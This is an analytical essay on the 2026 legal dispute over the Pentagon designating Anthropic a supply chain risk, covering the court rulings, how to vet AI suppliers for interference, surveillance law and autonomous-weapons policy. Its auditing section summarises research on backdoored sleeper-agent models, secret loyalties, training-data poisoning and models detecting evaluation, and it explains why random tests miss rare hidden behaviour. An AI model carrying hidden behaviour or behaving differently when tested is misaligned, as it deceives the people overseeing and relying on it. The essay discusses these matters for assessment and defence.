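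Judge Henderson disagreed with the majority over Section 4713. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, as *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reported. In her dissent, she interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, sabotage and malicious unwanted functions. Similarly, a rule against carrying "knives, guns or other dangerous items" onto a plane would not normally cover peanuts, even though peanuts can kill a passenger with an allergy. Henderson concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

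The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in its summary of the D.C. Circuit case, wrongly reports that Henderson argued Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. She concluded that it did not, and therefore, as Reason notes, found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

The statutory text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, a word it would hardly have needed if every item already required malice. Someone can "extract data" without malice, since many programs send usage data to their makers for ordinary reasons, and an agency might well want to stop them. The text also refers to "any person", which is plainly broader than "an adversary".

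But "any person" only describes who may pose the risk, and Henderson could accept that an American company, or one of its engineers, might commit a deceptive act. Congress may have dropped "adversary" simply so that agencies would not have to prove whom a saboteur worked for.

The majority's dictionary meaning is too broad. Every product designer skilfully controls a product's design in order to control how it works. If that is manipulation, Congress had no need to mention sabotage, and the maker of a spreadsheet program is a supply chain risk. Henderson similarly wrote that, on this view, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her reading seems better because a definition that nearly every supplier meets does not help officials identify the dangerous ones.

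### Less intrusive measures

The majority could reply that the definition is only the first test. An official must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". These requirements would prevent the spreadsheet from being excluded. On the majority's reading, they determine nearly all of which suppliers can be excluded, so it matters how strictly courts enforce them.

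Lin enforced the requirements of section 3252 strictly. She found that Hegseth had repeated the statute's sentence on less intrusive measures, with no sign that anyone had considered one. The section also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not include this.

The Pentagon had broken its own regulations too. They require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had moved such work on AI to his office. He did not claim that anyone had changed the regulations or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

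The speed of the process added to Lin's doubts. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo was ready on Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The only supporting document the Pentagon offered from before that weekend was a contractor's preliminary report of 26 February, which Lin found contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government called the procedural errors harmless and pointed out that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin answered that nobody could know what Congress would have done if the Pentagon had briefed it properly.

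The D.C. Circuit reviewed a decision based largely on the same memo but found no fault serious enough to matter. One of Lin's objections did not apply in that case, because the rule about the intelligence under secretary is in the regulations for Section 3252. The majority excused the lack of advance notice as harmless because the Pentagon later heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them. In *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, Miller (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon had been slow to tell it of that rejection.

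On less intrusive measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break". In the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the alternative was "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor, with the resulting delay and expense. This argument has some merit. A contractor may use Claude to write code for a component that another company builds into a weapon, and tracing all such uses would take a long time.

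But some milder measures needed no such inquiry. The Pentagon could have tested each new version of Claude before installing it, which would have dealt with the fear of hidden changes. It could also have kept Claude out of weapons and live operations, where a refusal would do the most harm, and left it in office work. That would have required finding out where Claude was in use, but the Pentagon had to do that anyway to remove it, and it allowed itself 180 days.

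Congress wrote "reasonably available", so cost is a fair consideration. But if the effort of sorting one use from another is enough to justify excluding a product entirely, the requirement will be weakest for the most widely used products, where exclusion does the most damage. CCIA points out that the majority also gave the Pentagon "more deference" on national security assessments. The definition is wide, and judges are reluctant to question the findings made under it.

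### Four suppliers

Examples make the differences easier to see. Suppose four companies each sell something for use in a national security system, so both statutes could apply. The last three are American and open about their terms.

| Supplier | Section 3252, as Lin read it | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells routers to which a foreign spy agency has hidden access | Covered | Covered | Covered |
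| Publishes a contractual ban on surveillance | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Sells a model that refuses some tasks because of its training | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cuts off customers who do not pay | Not covered | Covered, on the wording | Not covered |

A router maker whose products give a spy agency hidden access is the case Congress had in mind, and everyone would recognize it as a supply chain risk. This is true whether or not the company knows about the access, because the spy agency is itself an adversary acting by deception.

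It is unclear whether the majority's reading covers the published ban. The ban is only a contract term, so if a customer breaks it, the product keeps working and the supplier can only complain or sue. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude, and Henderson took its reading to cover contractors "willing and able" to enforce their terms. A supplier of paper maps with the same ban would presumably fall outside this reading, but a software company might not, since an official could predict that it would build the ban into its next version.

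The majority most clearly had the third kind of supplier in mind. Every major AI developer fits that description, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A developer that signed an "any lawful use" clause would still meet the majority's definition if its model refused some requests, though officials might then judge the risk too small to act on. Lin and Henderson would ask whether the developer had hidden anything. If it had secretly trained the model to give wrong answers about certain targets, both would probably regard that as sabotage.

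The company that cuts off non-payers fits the wording, because it "declines to allow" the use of its product, in the majority's sense of "deny", and does so by controlling how the product operates. But the less-intrusive-measures requirement should still protect the company, since the government can pay the bill. Federal contracts also usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute over money.

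The narrow readings also leave a gap. Suppose the same company announces during a war that it has tripled its price and will disconnect the army within days. It has deceived nobody, so it would not be a supply chain risk under Lin's reading or Henderson's. The government could usually rely on its contract instead, but this would be harder if the company were a subcontractor several layers down whose terms no official had read. Government lawyers raised the subcontractor problem in Anthropic's case, but Lin observed that Michael's memo did not mention it.

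### The effect on other contractors

The September ruling affects two groups of companies besides Anthropic. The first is companies that use Claude. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised contractors that month to look for supply chain risk clauses in their contracts, and to expect orders from agencies or prime contractors not to use Anthropic's products on the work covered. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

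Section 4713 does not require a contractor to drop Claude everywhere, but a company may find that cheaper than proving that none of its Pentagon work involved Claude. The lawful exclusion could therefore have some of the same effect as Hegseth's unlawful ban on all commercial dealings.

The other group is companies with their own licence terms, including almost all software sellers. Apple's iTunes licence forbids customers to use the software to make nuclear weapons. Many business programs also lock out users beyond the number the customer has paid for, or stop working when a subscription ends. CCIA argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for federal purchasing. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat".

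Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the broad reading could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. The majority held that Anthropic's speech was not the reason for its exclusion, but on the majority's reading, a company's public statement that it will stand by its terms is also evidence that it may enforce them.

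Thayer has replied that the state must be able to rely on what it installs, whatever the supplier's intentions. If a field hospital's defibrillator will not fire because a licence has lapsed, the patient is harmed even if the maker disclosed the condition in advance. Motive helps an official estimate how likely a failure is, but it does not make the failure less serious. The Pentagon is also unlikely to designate every company with a licence agreement as a supply chain risk, because that would leave it without software.

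The threat of designation can change how contractors bargain even if they don't fear mass designation. If almost all contractors meet the definition of a supply chain risk, a Secretary can choose which ones to threaten, and a company may learn that its terms are unacceptable only when negotiations are going badly. The threat may work without the Secretary ever making a designation that a court could review.

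The need for reliable products is a very good reason not to buy one with unacceptable conditions. It is also a reason to make prime contractors check their suppliers' terms before installing anything. It best supports using Section 4713 when officials discover a dangerous condition late, deep in the supply chain, and cannot rewrite the contracts in time. The Pentagon was not in that position with Anthropic, whose government terms had included its two usage bans from the beginning.

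## How a state can judge whether an AI supplier might interfere

Even with a settled legal definition of supply chain risk, an official must still estimate how likely a particular supplier is to interfere with what it sells. Much of that estimate concerns insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access to a system will misuse it. In an AI company, the most important insiders are those who can change a model's training data, its standing instructions or its weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

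A model can also go wrong because an outsider has broken in, or because training produced behaviour nobody wanted. Officials need to distinguish these possibilities, because vetting a developer's staff won't prevent a fault that none of them intended.

### Five sources of interference

Company policy is the easiest source of interference to see. Managers decide that a model should refuse certain tasks, engineers train it to refuse them, and many people in the company know about it. A company's leaders could also have a few engineers add a behaviour that is hidden from the customer and the rest of the staff.

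A rogue employee can interfere with an AI system without orders from management. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The change was so crude that users soon noticed it, but an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service would presumably be more careful.

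An outsider may steal an employee's password or, without entering the company's systems, plant material on websites from which the developer collects training data. The model may also misbehave even if no one has tampered with it. In her August judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin noted as undisputed background that models can depart from their developers' goals, and that the danger grows when they act with little human supervision.

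| Source | Who intends the harm | Who is likely to know | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Usually nobody; the company means to restrict use | Many of the staff | Written disclosure and realistic tests |
| Leaders acting secretly | A few executives | The engineers who make the change | Several people's approval for every change, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits |
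| Rogue or recruited employee | One person, perhaps working for a foreign state | Possibly nobody else | Limited access, logs and review by colleagues |
| Outsider who has broken in | A criminal or a spy agency | Possibly nobody in the company | Computer security and screening of training data |
| The model's own behaviour | Nobody | Possibly nobody | Tests, monitoring and limits on what the model may do alone |

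### Capability, intent and opportunity

Security analysts usually judge a deliberate threat by capability (the skill and resources to do the damage), intent (the wish to do it) and opportunity (access at a time when it would work). A locksmith has the capability to burgle the house next door, and the opportunity whenever its owners go on holiday, but the owners don't call the police because they have seen no sign of intent.

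Intent is the hardest of these to observe, and it can change quickly, for example when a company gets a new chief executive or an employee gets into debt. Cautious assessors therefore put a lot of effort into reducing opportunity, which they can see and control. For a model's unintended behaviour, assessors need to ask instead how often it occurs, whether anyone would notice, and how much harm it would do.

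By the summer, the government's case in Lin's court rested mostly on trust. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* reports that Lin opened the July hearing by observing that no evidence had emerged that Anthropic could sabotage Claude after delivery. In her judgment, she called trust the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on. The government's lawyers had argued that the Pentagon "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

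Trusting a supplier can mean expecting it to do what officials want, to tell them the truth, or to keep spies out of its systems. By refusing the "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that it would do what officials want. But it refused openly, which is hardly evidence of dishonesty, and the refusal had no bearing on its computer security. A supplier that openly refuses some work may be wrong for a particular customer, but it is no more likely than any other supplier to sabotage the work it accepts.

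### The risk memo of 2 March

Under Secretary Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely and that the model could drift or contain hidden biases. He also treated the company's hostility in the press as a sign of danger.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation if it felt its red lines had been crossed. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach an installed model, and in April it told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

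The supplier made this claim about its own product, but the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it, since the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems on which Claude was installed. Its lawyers instead wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

In May, the Pentagon was still claiming that Anthropic might cut off its AI at any time because of the company's "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier can end a contract or decline to provide the next version, which may hurt the customer over several months. The installed model keeps working in the meantime.

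On drift, Michael claimed that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, but the Pentagon's copy was fixed, so Anthropic could not introduce new data into it. A model can degrade this way if its developer hosts it and keeps changing it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested whether two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, could tell if numbers were prime, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

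A fixed model can become less accurate as the world changes. If an army starts using a new kind of vehicle, a model trained on pictures of the old ones may fail to recognise it. The remedy is a newer model, so this drift is a reason to accept the supplier's updates and does not show that the supplier will tamper with them.

The claim about hidden bias is harder to dismiss. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would depend on an opaque model controlled by a hostile company, and that the model might have "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's file about its own testing of Claude or why that testing would be inadequate. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

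Those findings were enough to decide the case, because the government had to support its decision with evidence. They do not establish that the Pentagon's tests would catch a well-hidden change, because Lin was ruling on the evidence before her, and the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence about testing.

Michael's complaint about the press was the only one of the four that concerned intent. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and that the risk rose as the company's manner became more hostile. The record contains no evidence that Anthropic's technical access to Claude changed during those weeks, so any increase in risk had to come from a change in its leaders' intentions.

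Some evidence suggests that grievances matter. In *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Michelle Keeney and colleagues at the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. Most of the saboteurs acted after a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with an employer. An official could reasonably take more care with a supplier after a bitter quarrel.

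But those saboteurs were individuals, and many had already left their jobs, so they are a poor guide to whether a large company would risk its business by corrupting its own product. The study also gives officials a reason to end a relationship with a supplier calmly, since threatening the company with ruin while its model is still in use could create the grievance they fear.

### A change made before delivery

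When the claims about remote access were no longer at issue, the government still worried that Anthropic could secretly alter a new version of Claude before delivering it. Evidence that a model stays fixed after delivery does not remove this concern, because a developer controls training for months before the customer sees the result.

In April, the appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* suggested that if the judges agreed with Lin about deployed models, the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would collapse too. The technical case did not collapse, and according to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered Anthropic's denial of a kill switch by noting that the company shapes each new version through training.

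The majority was mainly concerned with restrictions that Anthropic admits to building into Claude, while the government in Lin's court feared a change that Anthropic would conceal. Officials can deal with an admitted restriction by testing the model and negotiating, but neither would help with a concealed change that the tests missed.

Lin answers that the Pentagon could keep using the old version. This is a good answer for a few weeks or months but a less satisfactory one over several years, because an army that refuses every update will end up with a much weaker model than its rivals have.

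Anthropic had the capability and opportunity to alter Claude before delivery, as does every other developer that supplies the Pentagon. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic planned to interfere. Its leaders would also have had strong reasons not to, because the company could lose its government business and its other customers' trust if the interference were discovered.

The government's best reply is that a buyer who cannot reliably inspect a product has to rely partly on trust in its maker, and may sensibly prefer one that shares its aims. This is a sound reason for the Pentagon to choose another developer. But officials would also need to examine that developer's leaders, staff and security before concluding that it is safer. A company that accepts every contract term could still have a dishonest executive or careless engineers.

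### Anthropic's foreign staff

Michael also wrote in a court declaration that Anthropic employed "a large number of foreign nationals", including many from China, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*. He argued that this increased the risk if those employees complied with China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work.

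A state can reasonably worry that a supplier's employee might alter a model for a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Altering a model without colleagues noticing would take different access and skills from theft, but an intelligence service that can recruit an engineer to copy files might also ask one to change them.

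Michael acknowledged that other AI companies working with the Pentagon might pose similar risks, but he thought their security practices and record of responsible behaviour reduced those risks. He considered Anthropic's case "different" because of its leaders' intentions towards lawful military activity.

This argument confuses two of the sources of interference. An American executive's refusal to permit autonomous weapons does not make a Chinese engineer more likely to obey Beijing. The risk from such an engineer would depend on whether the company checks its staff, limits who can alter a model and reviews the changes they make. Michael's point about other companies' security practices was therefore the relevant one, but he needed to compare them with Anthropic's.

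The little public evidence on that comparison favours Anthropic. Drecksler reported in *Pentagon flags Anthropic’s foreign workforce as a national security risk* that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found it ironic that the Pentagon had singled out the company widely considered the most active in policing insider threats from foreign nationals. His remark is evidence only of Anthropic's reputation, and his organisation filed a brief supporting the company. Lin did not discuss the foreign staff in her August judgment.

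### What auditors have found in tests

Research by Anthropic's own staff could have supported the Pentagon's worry about hidden changes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a cue appeared, and then to do something harmful. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. The company's researchers later found that simple detectors, which read a model's internal activity, could identify the harmful behaviour almost perfectly, but they cautioned that the detectors might not work on models that had become deceptive in some other way.

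In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues then trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether four teams of auditors could find it without being told what it was. The three teams that identified it had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

Automated auditors did less well on the same model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reported that an AI agent found the underlying problem in 13% of its attempts under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the figure to 42%. An official relying on a single automated audit in 2025 would usually have missed the problem, though later agents may well be better.

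A particularly worrying hidden behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly serves a person, company or state while appearing to serve its user. Much of the interest in secret loyalties comes from research on how a small group might use AI to seize power. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models for auditors to investigate, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour trained into them, including secret loyalties. The success rate of automated auditors depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Some tools produced useful clues that the auditing agent failed to use.

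An outsider could cause similar trouble by poisoning training data. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that adding about 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to create a backdoor in every size of model they tested. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

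The backdoor in that study only made a model produce gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the models governments now buy, so the result does not show that anyone could plant a useful loyalty in Claude. It does suggest that a developer's honesty is not enough protection, because harmful material could come from outside without any employee knowing.

In all these experiments, researchers created the problem themselves, so they knew the right answer. The success rates therefore do not show how common hidden behaviour is in commercial models. They are more useful to an official deciding what access to demand from a developer. The team that could only send prompts failed, and the Pentagon's tests of Claude, as Lin described them, also consisted of sending prompts and judging the answers.

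A model may also behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Tests should therefore resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, and officials should keep checking a model after installing it.

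### Why random tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, and testers try prompts at random. If p is the chance that a single prompt reveals the behaviour and n is the number of tests, the chance that every test misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, the testers would have about a 90.5% chance of missing the behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about three million prompts, or about six million if they recognised the bad answer only half the time.

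Once in service, a model that handled a million prompts a day would produce the same behaviour about once a day on average. It might still go unnoticed, because one misleading answer among a million could easily pass for an ordinary mistake.

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If the behaviour depends on a cue that the testers never include, the tests will never reveal it. But a saboteur usually wants a behaviour to appear in particular circumstances, and testers can concentrate on those. If they choose prompts well enough that the behaviour appears once in 10,000 tests on average, a run of 100,000 tests has less than a one in 20,000 chance of missing it. For Anthropic, the obvious prompts to test would be tasks close to its two usage limits, where the Pentagon thought it had a motive to interfere.

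### How governments already vet suppliers

Governments have vetted suppliers for decades, mostly to protect secrets or to keep foreign states out of their equipment. These vetting methods deal with some sources of interference much better than others.

| Scheme | What officials mainly examine | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US facility clearance | The company and its senior managers | Engineers who never handle secrets may go unvetted |
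| US foreign-ownership review | Shareholders, directors, debts and foreign income | Domestic owners and ordinary staff |
| US contractor insider-threat programme | Cleared employees and their use of classified systems | Developers may train models on other systems |
| UK Huawei evaluation centre | Source code and equipment | Inspectors cannot read a model's weights like source code |
| US ban on Kaspersky | The product's access and Russia's power over its maker | Interference with no foreign state behind it |
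| EU rules on high-risk suppliers | Foreign influence, product quality and reliability of supply | Hidden behaviour in a model |

Anthropic had already passed the first two kinds of American check, because an applicant for a facility clearance must also disclose foreign ownership and influence. Since 2016, cleared contractors have also had to run insider-threat programmes, for which they must put a senior official in charge, train staff and report warning signs. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for cloud systems that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

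These approvals are decent evidence about the company's security and handling of secrets, but weaker evidence about Claude's behaviour, because an engineer can change how a model treats certain requests without seeing a classified document. A clearance also provides little evidence of how a company will act following a dispute that began after the vetting. The Pentagon could have reopened its review of Anthropic in February to examine these questions, instead of relying on a memo by its negotiator.

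Britain tried inspecting the product itself. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its equipment for British telecommunications networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw it. In 2019 the board reported serious faults and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed poor engineering and did not think the faults resulted from Chinese state interference.

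Inspectors could not be sure that the source code they examined matched the software running in the network. This check is easier for a fixed AI model, because officials can compute a digital fingerprint of the file they tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file they install. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. Understanding the file is much harder, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

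In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security based its case against Kaspersky mainly on the antivirus software's broad access to files, some executives' ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help, rather than on a fault in the software. The department did not need to prove that Kaspersky wanted to spy, because Russia had the motive and might be able to force the company to cooperate. It also let Kaspersky respond in writing.

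Anthropic's situation differed in nearly every respect. Its installed model gave the company no access to the Pentagon's files, and no foreign government had comparable power over the company. Michael's point about Chinese employees was the closest parallel, but a law that puts pressure on some of a company's engineers gives Beijing much less control than one that binds the company itself.

The EU's 2020 guidelines for 5G networks recommend that member states consider how easily a foreign government could interfere with a supplier. Signs of this risk include close links between the government and the supplier, weak legal checks on the government, and its ability to pressure the company. States also look at the quality of the supplier's products and whether it can keep delivering them. The guidelines are not binding, and countries have applied them unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission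 proposed compulsory measures against high-risk suppliers.

A European government applying these criteria to an American AI developer would have to consider the US government's influence over that developer, which the threats against Anthropic in February made plain. A foreign buyer might reasonably worry that an American president would one day order its supplier to stop serving it. For that buyer, a supplier willing to refuse its own government could be safer.

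### What a sound assessment would add

An assessor should first identify which of the five sources of interference is in question and what evidence bears on it. The assessor should be independent of the people negotiating the contract, and should show the company any factual claims about its technology before relying on them.

The most important addition would be a record of how the model was made. Developers should be able to show who changed the training data and instructions, who approved each change, and which version they delivered. If at least two people must approve every change, a rogue employee needs an accomplice. This rule does less to stop a chief executive who can choose the approvers, so employees also need a safe way to report secret orders to someone outside the company.

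Independent auditors should have access to the model's weights and, as far as possible, its training data. Developers will resist because these are among their most valuable secrets, and copying them to more places makes them easier to steal. A government could reduce that risk by having security-cleared auditors work on the developer's premises. It could also reserve the deepest inspections for models that will help with weapons, intelligence or other work where one hidden behaviour could do great harm.

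Officials should test each new version on realistic tasks and compare it with the version they already use. They should seek an explanation for any sudden change in how the model treats a particular country, company or politician. They should also monitor the model themselves while it is in use, as Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. They could check important answers against a second model from another developer, though the two might share some faults if they were trained on similar data.

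All of this should apply to every developer that supplies the same kind of system. When a developer signs an "any lawful use" clause, the government gets permission to use the model but learns nothing about poisoned data, foreign recruits or secret loyalties. If the Pentagon had inspected Anthropic's replacements less closely because they accepted its terms, it would have reduced its risk of refusals, but possibly at the expense of more risk of sabotage.

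No assessment can prove that a model contains nothing hidden, so officials also have to decide how much to depend on it. They can let a model they still have some doubts about summarise public reports, where a person can check the sources, but keep it out of decisions that nobody has time to review. For a missile-defence system that has to act within seconds, a backup that works without the model may reduce the risk more than another hundred thousand tests would.

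## What "any lawful use" allows

A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause gives up its own list of forbidden uses and relies on legal limits instead. The contract in effect bans any use that a statute bans, but it adds no protection if no law covers the use or if officials can rewrite the rule that does. The clause's effect also depends heavily on who interprets the law, which for a secret programme is usually the government's own lawyers.

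The two uses that Anthropic refused to permit are regulated very differently. Surveillance law is extensive but has gaps, while the Pentagon has written most of the rules on autonomous weapons itself.

### How surveillance law treats Americans

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to tap a phone or open a letter. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect the records a bank keeps on its customers, or the numbers people dial, because people have shared that information with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court made an exception, ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from their phone company.

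The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers spying inside the United States. An agency that wants to wiretap an American it suspects of working for Russia must first get approval from a special court that meets in secret. A 2008 amendment let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target.

Most other intelligence gathering, especially overseas, comes under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when they handle information about Americans. A president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

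Agencies that target foreigners also pick up Americans' messages. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda. The agency is allowed to keep the American messages it obtains "incidentally", but can search them only in a targeted way, for instance for a suspected spy. Its authors complain that officials use milder terms for building such a database and reserve "mass domestic surveillance" for searching it en masse, which they do not do.

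Definitions of this kind have misled the public before. In 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, although it was collecting their phone records in bulk. Three years later the Pentagon changed its manual so that information would count as "collected" once an agency received it. This was an improvement, but the Pentagon made the change alone and could reverse it. A contract that bans "mass surveillance" without defining it leaves the same room to argue about what the term covers.

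### A profile made from lawful records

The largest gap concerns data that agencies buy. The Fourth Amendment and FISA mainly restrict what the government may seize, intercept or compel a company to hand over, and an agency that pays a data broker does none of these. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought location data and did not think *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone locations, required a warrant for a purchase. Its staff needed special permission to search the American part of the data, and had received it five times in two and a half years.

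Suppose an agency buys location data from phone apps. The file contains no names, but one phone is at the same house every night and at the same school most weekdays. A property register names the owner of the house, and the school's website lists a teacher with that name. Browsing data sold by an advertising broker shows that someone at the address has been reading about a strike. Public photographs show the teacher at two protests, and the location file shows which other phones were there and where those phones are at night.

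All of these records are public or for sale, and together they give the agency the teacher's name, job, politics and friends. A human analyst could compile this profile for one person in an afternoon, but not for a million people. A model can match the records for everyone in them, read the posts and browsing histories, summarize each person and rank them. The guest authors imagine a "presumed loyalty" score for each citizen. The model would also repeat its mistakes across a million people, for example by attributing what a lodger reads to the teacher.

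The guest authors' claim that agencies can do whatever they want with most data they buy is too broad. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The procedures under Executive Order 12333 also require Pentagon intelligence staff to have an authorised purpose for collecting information about Americans. A loyalty score for the whole population would probably break both rules.

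A search for foreign agents among people who work near military bases would be much easier to justify, and the resulting profiles might contain much the same information. The Supreme Court has not decided whether combining lawfully held records can itself be a search. To argue that it can, a future plaintiff could cite the Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* that a long record of movements reveals far more than any one trip.

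### Who decides what is lawful

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. Justice Department lawyers advised that he had inherent constitutional power to do so. Other officials in the department thought the programme so plainly unlawful that they threatened to resign, some without knowing what the programme was.

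In 2006 the government moved its collection of phone records under the FISA court's supervision. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the collection, and Congress ended it a few weeks later. For those nine years the executive and a secret court had treated the programme as lawful. A developer with an "any lawful use" clause could have argued that it was unlawful, but only if the developer knew about it. Citizens had a similar problem, because courts usually require people who sue over secret surveillance to show that it affected them.

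The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum makes agency heads and commanders responsible for compliance, but it does not change the rules on lawful purchases of data, and the officials it restrains can often issue the authorisation themselves.

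### What Directive 3000.09 requires

General law still applies to autonomous weapons, so a commander may not deliberately attack civilians, whether a soldier or a machine fires. The specific rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

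The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that it has passed realistic tests, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

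Weapons exempt from this senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship or base, where a person would be too slow. The deputy secretary may also waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

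Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which would mean that a person selects each target or specific group of targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the directive requires only that someone assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Analysts had been correcting this mistake for years. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

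The directive therefore allows the Pentagon, after the reviews, to field the kind of weapon that Anthropic's ban covered. Under "any lawful use", a developer could not then object under its contract to its model running such a weapon. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute concerned future use.

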